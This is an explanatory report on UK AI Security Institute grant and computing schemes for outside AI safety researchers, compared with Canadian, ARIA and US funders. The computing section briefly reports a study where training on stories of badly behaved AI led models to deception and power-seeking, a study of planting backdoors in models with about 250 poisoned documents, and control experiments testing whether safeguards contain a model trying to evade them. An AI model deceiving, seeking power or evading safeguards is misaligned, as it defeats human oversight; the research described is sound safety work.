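# UK AI Security Institute grants and computing support for independent AI safety research

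## What AISI offers outside researchers, and how its schemes developed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test advanced AI models and study the dangers these models may pose. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, mainly at universities and non-profits, for work on making AI systems safe. The largest grants reach £1 million, and some include computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

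The government set up the institute after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to Granted, a website that lists research funding. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its main work has always been testing. In 2024 the UK government described its goal as testing the most advanced AI systems (*Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*). The Straits Times reported that it now examines the most powerful models before their developers release them (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute says it has over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models.

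AISI staff also do their own research. In one recent study, they compared closed models on cyber tasks with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two leading open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Another team ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*.

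The case for paying outsiders as well rests mostly on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. In the UK government's press release for AISI's largest scheme, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He argued that progress was too slow for the pace of AI development, and hoped that money, computing power and people from several disciplines would bring more ideas to the problem. AISI strengthened that argument in a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and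 that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Testing can show a government that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't supply the missing safety techniques.

*Grants* tells applicants that AISI may use their findings in its own model testing and policy advice. AISI also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition funders call additionality.

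### What a researcher can receive

The simplest form of support is a cash grant for project costs such as salaries and equipment. AISI's Challenge Fund, a scheme for smaller projects, pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has reported on agreed milestones. A university that spends £10,000 in a project's first month therefore has to cover that amount itself until AISI pays. AISI will consider one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

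Computing time is the use of someone else's machines for a fixed number of hours. Funders usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. For a sense of scale, Sovereign AI, a separate £500 million government unit that backs British AI companies, offers startups up to 1 million GPU-hours each on public supercomputers, as DSIT announced in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That is enough to run about 114 processors continuously for a year.

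Cloud credits serve a similar purpose. They are prepaid use of a commercial provider's computers and can't be spent elsewhere. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered up to £5 million in credits to the Alignment Project, AISI's largest scheme. With cloud credits, a researcher can run an open-weight model, look inside it and change it. API credits are more limited. They prepay for questions that a program sends to a company's model through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the company's computers, and the researcher usually gets only its answers.

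In the Challenge Fund, AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert on its staff who helps improve the proposal before any award is made. The Alignment Project fund offers successful applicants a researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout the project" (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). This may be very useful to mathematicians or psychologists who are new to alignment, and the fund set out to attract people from such fields.

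The Alignment Project also offers the prospect of venture investment, in which private investors fund a company in return for a share of it. This suits a team with an alignment product to sell. The founders give up part of their ownership, which they would not have to do for a grant, and the investor will want the company to grow.

A grant-maker pays towards a stated project and expects an account of it, whereas someone who makes a plain gift keeps no say in how the money is used. AISI's grant funding agreement commits the recipient to progress reports and regular meetings as well as to the research. Under a contract, the buyer decides what it wants, pays a price and can complain if the goods fall short. *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a £100 million government procurement scheme for companies to develop AI tools for public services.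 With a grant, the researcher normally proposes the idea, within subjects that the funder has chosen, and the funder accepts that the research may fail. Official paperwork can use both terms for the same scheme. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, carried a notice for the Challenge Fund under the heading "Contract summary", with "GRANT" as the type of procedure.

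### What "independent" can mean

People who call safety research independent may mean that the researchers work outside the AI companies, work outside government, or are free to reach and publish findings their funder would rather not see. Research often has some of these properties but not others.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, meant independent of the AI companies when she explained OpenAI's support for the Alignment Project by saying, "We need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" (Computer Weekly, *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). The Prime Minister's office used the word in the same way in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which offered companies "independent evaluation" of their models by AISI. AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it is part of a government department.

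The government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. It will be a non-profit organisation outside any department, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Although legally independent, the lab will still depend on its funders. It will start with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it in computing and model credits.

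Freedom to publish is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on what the agreement permits and what the researcher could lose. A professor who holds an AISI grant and uses an AI company's credits works for neither of them. But her university post would protect her only in part if the agreement let a funder hold back her paper, or if she needed the same company's credits for her next project. Government scientists can also deliver unwelcome news, as AISI did in its November letter. The public could read that letter because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it.

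### Three schemes in fifteen months

AISI announced its first scheme for outside researchers, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, in May 2024 and its third in July 2025. Granted gives the planned total for the Systemic AI Safety Grants as £8.5 million. Cummings (2026) reported the outcome of their first phase in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The latest official figures for the Alignment Project are in DSIT's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and on the project's website.

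| Scheme | Launch | Total | Size of award | Status | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 (announcement) | £8.5m planned; about £4m in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Closed; 20 projects under way in May 2026 | Granted; Cummings; AI Security Institute |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Last known deadline 1 August 2025; number of awards unknown | AI Security Institute; Contracts Finder |
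| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | Over £15m at launch; over £27m by February 2026 | £50,000 to £1m | Closed; about 60 projects; no second round by August 2026 | UK government; DSIT; AI Security Institute |

The Systemic grants were for research on what happens once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, rather than on how a single model behaves in a test. AISI first announced them at the AI summit in Seoul. An early notice, My Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, named UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, as AISI's partner. The call was for work on dangers such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks in sectors that might adopt AI within two to five years, according to the *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* notice. Twenty awards at the £200,000 ceiling come to exactly £4 million, so either nearly every winner received close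 to the maximum, or the £4 million figure was calculated from the ceiling and the true sum is smaller. Cummings wrote in March 2026 that AISI planned later rounds with larger awards. Those rounds would account for the other £4.5 million, but by the end of May AISI's grants page still listed only the original 20 projects and showed applications as closed.

The Challenge Fund followed within weeks of the institute's change of name. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government presented it as the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute, but the Systemic grants had come earlier, under the institute's old name. Universities and non-profits worldwide could propose work on subjects such as AI misuse, protecting critical systems and human oversight of AI that acts on its own.

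It is hard to tell what the Challenge Fund has achieved, or even how many projects it has funded. Its £5 million budget would pay for 25 projects at the maximum award or 100 at the minimum. When the fund launched on 5 March 2025, the government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, or by 28 May. AISI was still holding a webinar for applicants on 12 June, and on 3 July it published a notice that gave them until 1 August. Decisions were not necessarily late, since AISI may have been taking applications in batches and its timetable allowed roughly eight to ten weeks for each one. According to Granted, the first round has been through review. AISI's grants page doesn't list how many awards resulted or their value, so it is unclear how much of the £5 million has reached researchers.

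With the Alignment Project, AISI moved from spending a departmental budget to leading a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies that jointly fund the work. The maximum grant rose fivefold, to £1 million. The fund grew from over £15 million to over £27 million in less than seven months, with OpenAI among the new contributors. DSIT announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, on 20 February 2026.

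Official accounts differ on what the £27 million represents. In February, DSIT described it as money "now available" for alignment research. AISI later wrote on the project's website that it had "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round. If AISI is right, the average award was about £450,000 and the first round used up the fund. If DSIT's wording is more accurate, some of the money may have been left for a second round, which would make the average lower. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes AWS's credits. If it includes the full £5 million that AWS offered, the cash comes to £22 million, or about £367,000 a project.

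### The position at the end of 2026

DSIT said in February that a second round of the Alignment Project was "due to open this summer". By 13 August AISI had closed applications and said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run "further academic grant programs". It gave no reason on the site. The first round may have used up the full £27 million, but AISI may equally have lacked the staff to assess and supervise another 60 projects.

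AISI as a whole is well funded. The government's June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the Chancellor confirmed the sum in the Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury said the new money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. It did not mention grants to outside researchers or say how many years the money has to cover.

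"Research" could include research by other people, so the wording does not rule out grants. But elsewhere in the same package, the Treasury explicitly funded outsiders, setting aside £25 million for a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators and promising £60 million more for a procurement scheme that covers AI security. Neither belongs to AISI, though the £25 million fund is easy to confuse with AISI's own Challenge Fund. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK, which had lobbied for more AISI funding, welcomed the £120 million and also named no AISI grant scheme.

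AISI has new work of its own to pay for. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, as WAM reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and his office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This work draws on the same scientists who would sponsor and advise outside projects. AISI appears to have opened no new call by the start of December 2026, and applicants had only its August statement to guide them, which gave no date or budget.

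## Choosing who runs the scheme

Before AISI can open another grant programme, DSIT must choose who will run it. The body in charge usually decides who can apply, who reads the proposals and how soon applicants hear back. It may also be able to stop the scheme partway through. AISI ran the Challenge Fund itself but shared the work on the Systemic AI Safety Grants with two national research funders. Canada gave a similar job to a charity, and the United States has used its general science funder. The UK government also pays for AI safety research through a separate agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which cancelled a large part of its programme in 2025.

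### AISI alone, and AISI with the research councils

In the Challenge Fund, AISI sets the priority topics, helps shortlisted applicants with their proposals and makes the awards on DSIT's behalf. This suits a subject that changes every few months, because people who test AI models for a living can tell whether a proposed experiment is already out of date. They can also use the results, but they have their own research interests. An AISI scientist might overrate a proposal because it extends her team's work, or underrate one that aims to show that AISI's tests are unreliable.

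Because it worked alone, AISI also had to learn how to run a grants office. In the fund's official listing, AISI (2025) allowed itself up to 12 weeks to consider an expression of interest, the short first-stage application, and up to 12 more to decide on a full proposal. Decisions could therefore take 24 weeks, not counting the time spent writing, although the UK government had promised to announce winners within 12 weeks. AISI also planned to pay only at the end of each project, after approving a final report, which could have left a university waiting for as much as £200,000.

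These appear to have been the AI Security Institute's first terms, which it later improved. By May 2026 it was offering a decision in about ten weeks: up to four for shortlisting, two for the full application and four for the final choice. It had also moved to monthly payments.

For the Systemic grants, AISI worked with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI): the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. According to AISI's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the two bodies ran the peer review and handled the awards, while AISI made the final decision. The partnership gave AISI far more reviewers than it could have supplied from its own staff. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that there were more than 300 applications and that over 150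 outside reviewers took part in the first stage. If three people spent two hours each on every application, the reading would take 1,800 hours, which is about a year of one employee's time, or 12 hours for each of 150 reviewers.

The scheme could use peer review and still make decisions quickly. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, and the timetable in AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* scheduled final decisions by mid-January and project starts on 5 February. That allowed about seven weeks from deadline to decision, including Christmas, which is faster than the Challenge Fund's improved timetable.

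The long wait came before applications opened. The government at first called the awards "fast grants", in *Systemic AI safety fast grants*. It announced the money in May 2024 but did not invite proposals until 15 October. Setting up the partnership may have taken some of that time. The government also changed before the launch. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that a Conservative minister, Michelle Donelan, announced the scheme and the new Labour government launched it.

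Using UKRI's system narrowed the field of applicants. The project lead had to work for an eligible UK organisation, and partners abroad could receive no more than 30% of the money, or £60,000 from a £200,000 grant. Researchers abroad therefore needed a colleague at an eligible UK organisation to lead the bid, which the Challenge Fund did not require.

The Systemic grants survived the change of government, but the first phase is harder to judge without a second, because AISI had told applicants that one of its main measures of success would be whether the early projects identified good subjects for larger grants. The "renewed security focus" that ministers announced with the Challenge Fund may explain why there was no second phase, though AISI doesn't appear to have given a reason.

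### The Haldane principle and its limits

The usual British argument for giving research money to a research council rests on the Haldane principle, under which ministers set the broad priorities and researchers judge the individual proposals. The principle is named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a review of government in 1918, and for most of its history it was a convention with no legal definition.

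That changed with the legislation that created UKRI, although the original bill left the principle out despite the government's promise to strengthen it. Soft Machines' blog post *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* pointed out that the bill let the Secretary of State direct how UKRI spent its grants and obliged UKRI to comply. In section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, Parliament defined the principle as the view that "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, for instance through peer review. Naomi Weir, who followed the bill for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, listed this definition among the changes made before the bill became law.

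This gives researchers less protection than they might expect. Ministers must "have regard to" the principle, so they have to consider it but can still decide against it. They also kept the power to direct UKRI's spending under section 102 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. The definition requires an evaluation before the final decision but doesn't specify who makes that decision.

The duty in section 103 to consider the Haldane principle applies when the Secretary of State gives UKRI money for the research councils' work, sets conditions on that money or issues a direction about it. It doesn't apply when a department makes grants to researchers itself, so on the section's wording DSIT had no duty to consider the principle when AISI made awards from the Challenge Fund. The section doesn't cover ARIA's grants either, because ARIA is not part of UKRI.

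It is less clear whether the duty applied to the Systemic grants. UKRI paid the winners under its standard terms, so the duty may have applied when DSIT provided the money. Even if it did, AISI could make the final choice without departing from the principle as Parliament defined it, because the reviewers and an expert panel had evaluated the proposals first. Giving researchers the final decision would require a stricter rule than the one in the Act.

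### Canada's grants through a charity

Canada's government has a less direct role in choosing projects. It launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 and awarded C$27 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, to run a research programme that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) calls independent. The money comes from the federal industry department.

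The national institute still influences the topics. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call aimed at social scientists and humanities scholars, required applicants to explain how their work addressed the institute's priority areas. The programme's research council and outside experts then judged the proposals. Potential benefit to society counted for 35% of the score and originality for 25%. Applicants' research records, feasibility and the mix of disciplines made up the rest. The published procedure gave ministers no part in choosing the projects.

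CIFAR's grants are small. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In the later call, CIFAR offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years and capped computing costs at 20%. Applicants had six weeks to apply, the same as for the Systemic grants. Applications closed on 14 November 2025, and CIFAR expected to decide in January, seven to eleven weeks later. It had planned to fund up to six projects but announced eight.

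CIFAR made its first awards at an awkward time. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (June 2025) reported that the new grants came amid a worldwide shift from regulating AI to encouraging its use. The programme continued, probably in part because C$27 million had already been assigned to it.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's subject matter also widened. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the institute would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI might threaten human survival. A year later, CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the UK AISI's Alignment Project, each worth up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Those projects may well concern present-day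 systems, but alignment is also central to worries about more powerful ones. Australia's AI Safety Institute supports the Alignment Project as well. DSIT lists it as a member of the funding coalition but doesn't say how much it contributed.

It is less clear whether CIFAR is spending quickly enough. It awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. Adding the C$1 million for alignment and eight new projects at the maximum of C$140,000 each brings the total to about C$4.5 million, or a sixth of the C$27 million. CIFAR may have committed more to later years or to other activities, such as its postdoctoral fellowships. But if a charity takes years to spend money meant for an urgent problem, the delay is a serious drawback of the independence the government has gained.

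A national programme also draws on a small group of experts. The two co-directors of Canada's programme, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, are affiliated with Mila and the Vector Institute, two of the country's main AI research centres, and the work Davidson highlighted included projects by both centres. There is no evidence that either co-director judged a proposal from their own institution. Canada has so few large AI centres that excluding these two would remove many of the best applicants, so the programme needs clear rules on when a reviewer must step aside.

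### ARIA's change of course

ARIA gives its programme directors wide freedom to design a programme and redirect its money. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the first director, wanted to show that AI could work in places such as electricity grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. He divided the programme into three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning to build AI systems that could use those tools, and practical applications.

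ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the budget, on a single grant for the machine learning part. According to the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. The winner had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security, so applicants had to think about how to build an organisation as well as what research to do. The successful team would have started at the beginning of 2026.

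ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that companies would probably produce many of the abilities he wanted without ARIA's help. He told ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not end up choosing no team, and the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him until then that ARIA could withdraw so late.

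The five machine learning teams lost the competition they had been preparing for, after more than 17 months of combined work. ARIA had funded the preparation, but the teams could have spent that time on other bids. The researchers building the proof tools kept their contracts and objectives, and Ammann confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million would go to their part of the programme.

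Teams working on applications came somewhere in between. ARIA promised on its main *Safeguarded AI* page to fund existing projects to their scheduled end, but it dropped the second round it had planned for physical systems and considered extensions for only a few teams. HASH, a start-up working on medicine supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models for the programme, but projects of that kind no longer had a planned next stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists several of the theory projects as closed, though they may simply have finished.

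Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, is now its director. Her plan concentrates on cybersecurity. One reason she gave for the change was that governments had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified safeguards.

The decision may well have kept ARIA from spending £18 million on work that commercial models were about to overtake. But in Dalrymple's account, a handful of people at ARIA made it over two conversations, and he mentioned no outside panel that tested his forecast. Nobody could have stopped him if he was wrong about what companies would build. ARIA has at least become more open with applicants about the risk that its plans will change. It reviews proposals for its current cybersecurity call every quarter and warns that it may make no awards that quarter, pause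 the call or close it early.

### The US science funder

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, opened a competition in February 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gave applicants about three months to write a full proposal for the first deadline, twice as long as AISI and CIFAR allowed, and set a second deadline in January 2024. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each, far more than the £200,000 limit in AISI's first two schemes. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers. If NSF spent all of it on those 11 projects, private money covered almost half their funding.

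A general science funder has the staff and procedures to make large university grants, and it normally asks outside scientists to review proposals. But applicants tend to propose what their departments already do. Most of the 11 projects concerned robots, self-driving cars, power systems or the theory of machines that learn by trial and error. Only two, led from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, were clearly about AI that generates text or other content. This was useful safety research, but much of it was not closely related to the frontier models that AISI tests.

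NSF has since archived the programme. It developed a newer scheme, AI Forge, with DARPA, the US military's research agency. This scheme has a different purpose, and NSF's *AI Forge* describes it as a programme for national security. The White House chose its three subjects, which DARPA (2026) traced to the government's AI Action Plan. They are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA defined the detailed challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies. Safety researchers would recognise all three subjects, so some could probably continue similar work under AI Forge, but they would have less say in the purpose of that work.

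Granted AI, a grants-information site, expected awards of roughly $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, open only to universities. A non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the solicitations. But a large partnership takes time to start. In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

### Speed, expertise and distance from ministers

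AISI's technical knowledge is a better reason than speed for it to run a scheme alone. The partnership with EPSRC and Innovate UK had a shorter planned timetable than either version of the Challenge Fund, at least after applications opened. CIFAR's was similar. It isn't known how closely any of the three bodies kept to these timetables, but the plans don't support the idea that outside review must add months.

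It is harder to assess how independent the schemes are from ministers. No published account describes a minister choosing or blocking a project, although such interference would be difficult to see from outside. Ministers did shape how AISI presented its grants. Peter Kyle, the digital secretary, launched the Systemic grants as a way to build public trust and speed up the use of AI, and the government gave much the same reasons for the Challenge Fund. The research councils' involvement made no obvious difference to that message.

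A more ordinary danger for researchers was that the next funding round would never come. This happened to ARIA's teams, and may have happened to the Systemic grant holders who hoped for a second phase. Peer review offers little protection, because reviewers judge proposals but don't control the budget. Multi-year funding, like the C$27 million for CIFAR, should protect researchers better, provided the government can't easily take it back.

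For an open call that may attract hundreds of applications, the Systemic arrangement looks like the better of the two AISI has tried. AISI can set the subject and make the final choice, while outside reviewers make it harder for it to favour friends or ignore critics. To get the full benefit, AISI would need to publish how often its choices differed from the panel's recommendations. Acting alone makes more sense for small projects tied closely to AISI's own testing, or when the best researchers work abroad.

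| Who runs the scheme | Case | Size of award | Time from deadline or application to decision | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute alone | AISI's Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | About 10 weeks; over 24 in the slower timetable | Staff favour work close to their own | No public list of winners, or mostly past collaborators on it |
| Institute with research councils | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | About 7 weeks planned | Early projects finish with no larger grants to follow | A promised second phase has no date or budget |
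| Charity for a national institute | CIFAR in Canada | C$100,000 for one year, then up to C$140,000 over two | 7 to 11 weeks planned | A small circle of experts shares out the money, or spends it too slowly | Repeated awards to reviewers' own institutions; a large unspent balance |
| Arm's-length agency | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Up to £18m planned for one team | Quarterly reviews in the current call | The director changes course after teams have prepared their bids | The director publicly doubts the aims of an open call |
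| General science funder | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $990,000 on average | Unknown | Researchers relabel their existing work as AI safety | Few projects study frontier models |

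## Supplying computing power

A grant that covers a researcher's salary may not cover enough computing power to run her experiment. AISI can support researchers with time on a public supercomputer, credits for a commercial cloud, or money for computing. Each has its own application process, delays and deadline for use. Much safety research can be done without any of them.

### Which research needs many processors

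The safety research that needs the most computing power involves training models. Geodesic Research tested whether language models behave worse after training on stories about dangerous AI. The group had to control all the training text, so it built open-source models from scratch. It wrote fake news, research articles and fiction in which AI behaved well or badly, and added them to the training text. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that stories about badly behaved AI led to deception and power-seeking, while stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. The stories about good AI had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the text. Geodesic did the work with AISI on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol.

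AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used the same machine to study how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later. About 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, though most people had assumed that bigger models would need proportionally more.

Showing this required training more than one model, and such comparisons quickly become expensive. An experiment with four model sizes and three amounts of malicious text takes 12 training runs, or 36 if the team does each one three times to rule out chance. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually costs far less. Theory, economics and policy research may need only a laptop. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and experimental work and would also consider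 policy studies. Some of its 60 or so projects therefore probably need no extra computing.

British researchers' demand for more processors is easier to show than how far they are behind the companies. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government admitted that public systems were "routinely oversubscribed" and that some researchers looked elsewhere or limited their ambitions. A year later, the University of Bristol reported that every call for time on Isambard-AI had been oversubscribed. By then the machine had served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. But almost anything valuable and free will be oversubscribed, and neither account gives the number of good projects that did not get computing time.

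According to DSIT, the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025, while the UK government planned to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. Even at $1.50 to the pound, the companies committed 100 times as much in one year as the government did for about five. This comparison overstates the problem for safety researchers, because the companies are building mainly for paying customers, and a university team needs only enough processors for a convincing experiment. There seems to be no official count of the safety experiments that researchers have abandoned or shrunk for lack of processors.

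### Time on a public supercomputer

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the government's scheme for giving researchers, smaller companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. Isambard-AI, the largest, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. The scheme's other original machine, Dawn in Cambridge, ran on Intel chips. It had supported over 350 projects by January 2026, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Dawn's replacement, Zenith, uses AMD chips. The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024.

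Most newcomers to AIRR start with the Gateway route. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a researcher at an eligible UK organisation can request 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine through AIRRPortal. One member of the delivery team lightly reviews the application for a new use of AI, useful results and a link to government priorities, then places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI allocates the available time, starting with the top tier and giving priority to first-time users. If there isn't enough for everyone in a tier, it uses a partial lottery.

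Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. They have three months to use their hours and can't postpone the start once UKRI has made the award. Anyone who uses more than 90% of the allocation before the three months end can ask for another 50%, which brings the maximum to 15,000 GPU-hours. Unsuccessful applicants must submit a new application if they want to be considered again. The scheme provides no money, so a safety researcher would still need a grant or a university post to pay her salary.

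Safety research fits the Gateway route reasonably well. The suggested topics include algorithms that resist deliberate attack and algorithms that can explain their decisions. In 2026 the UK government's *AI open access call* offered larger allocations, of between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, from a total of 8 million. It named six priority areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A safety team could have applied under the last of these, which covers new algorithms and software, but only by presenting its work as a contribution to scientific discovery.

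The open access call also required more of applicants, who had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research depended on having more of them. Each applicant then reviewed up to five competing proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. Applications closed on 17 July 2026, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August, just over five weeks later. That is quick for an allocation of this size, but it helps only teams that are ready when a call opens.

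The government has at least made large allocations easier to get. An earlier UKRI call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours and a minimum request of 200,000, so it could support at most 40 projects. A later call with the same budget lowered the minimum to 50,000, which raised the limit to 160 projects.

Isambard-AI runs the tools that AI researchers already use, including PyTorch and Hugging Face, and AIRRPortal creates accounts and storage within seconds of a project's approval, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The staff who run the machine don't control allocations. *Applying for Access*, a guide from BriCS, the university's supercomputing centre, says they can't grant more hours or change a project's end date. They also can't offer general test access, so a team's first mistakes usually use up part of its allocation.

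UKRI required researchers on the Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships to use a Gateway allocation to run tests and fix technical problems before their fellowships began. On its former Innovator route, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for teams that had not completed a Gateway project, and withheld the full allocation until they had shown that their plan worked. AISI could ask its grant holders to run similar tests while they wait for their funding agreements.

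Public machines also come with conditions. The government can pause a project on Isambard-AI to make room for urgent national work. The original grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, require users to share useful results with the public. That suits most academics, but it could be a problem for a team that discovers a reliable way to make a model dangerous.

### How much of the machines AISI can use

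The government gave safety research as one reason for buying these computers. When ministers tripled the AIRR budget to £300 million in November 2023, they promised AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, "priority access" (Business News Wales, *Investment Boost Making British AI Supercomputing 30 Times More Powerful*, 2023). The terms for Isambard-AI also list AI safety research among its purposes and name the taskforce as a user.

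In July 2025 DSIT guaranteed AISI a dedicated track, which the institute allocates itself. Neither the guarantee nor the Isambard-AI terms specify the size of AISI's share, and it is unclear how much of AISI's computing time outside researchers can use. DSIT said the track was for AISI's own safety and security work, such as testing models, whereas it explicitly included sponsored companies in the Sovereign AI unit's similar track. Geodesic, an outside group working with AISI, got access to Isambard-AI, but it is unclear whether it used AISI's share.

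Even a small share of Isambard-AI would help grant holders considerably. If all its processors ran without a break for a year, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours. With 1% of that, or 477,000 GPU-hours, AISI could give 47 projects the equivalent of a Gateway award each, though maintenance would reduce the total in practice. AISI would have to limit the offer to teams in the UK unless the government relaxed the access rules, although the Alignment Project funds researchers in eight countries.

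### Cloud credits from AWS and others

Cloud credits avoid that restriction, which is probably their main advantage for an international scheme. A researcher opens an account with the provider, chooses a machine and starts work without waiting for a fortnightly lottery, and the provider deducts the cost from her balance. When AWS offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in credits in July 2025, the UK government said the credits would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". John Davies of AWS said researchers would use them to stress-test models and run control experiments, which test whether safeguards can contain a model that is trying to get around them.

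Applicants learned much less about how to get the credits. On 13 August 2025, four weeks before expressions of interest were due, AISI said it had a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers" but would explain how it would allocate AWS credits "in due course". Researchers therefore had to estimate their budgets without knowing whether they would get credits or should ask for cash. They could revise their figures in the full application in October, and AISI may have given shortlisted teams the details privately.

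AISI does not appear to have published those details since, so outsiders can't tell which projects received credits, how AISI decided on the amounts or how much of the £5 million researchers have spent. Cloud credits usually expire, so the expiry date matters too, and it isn't clear what happens to credits that a project doesn't need. AISI could publish the totals without revealing anything sensitive about the experiments.

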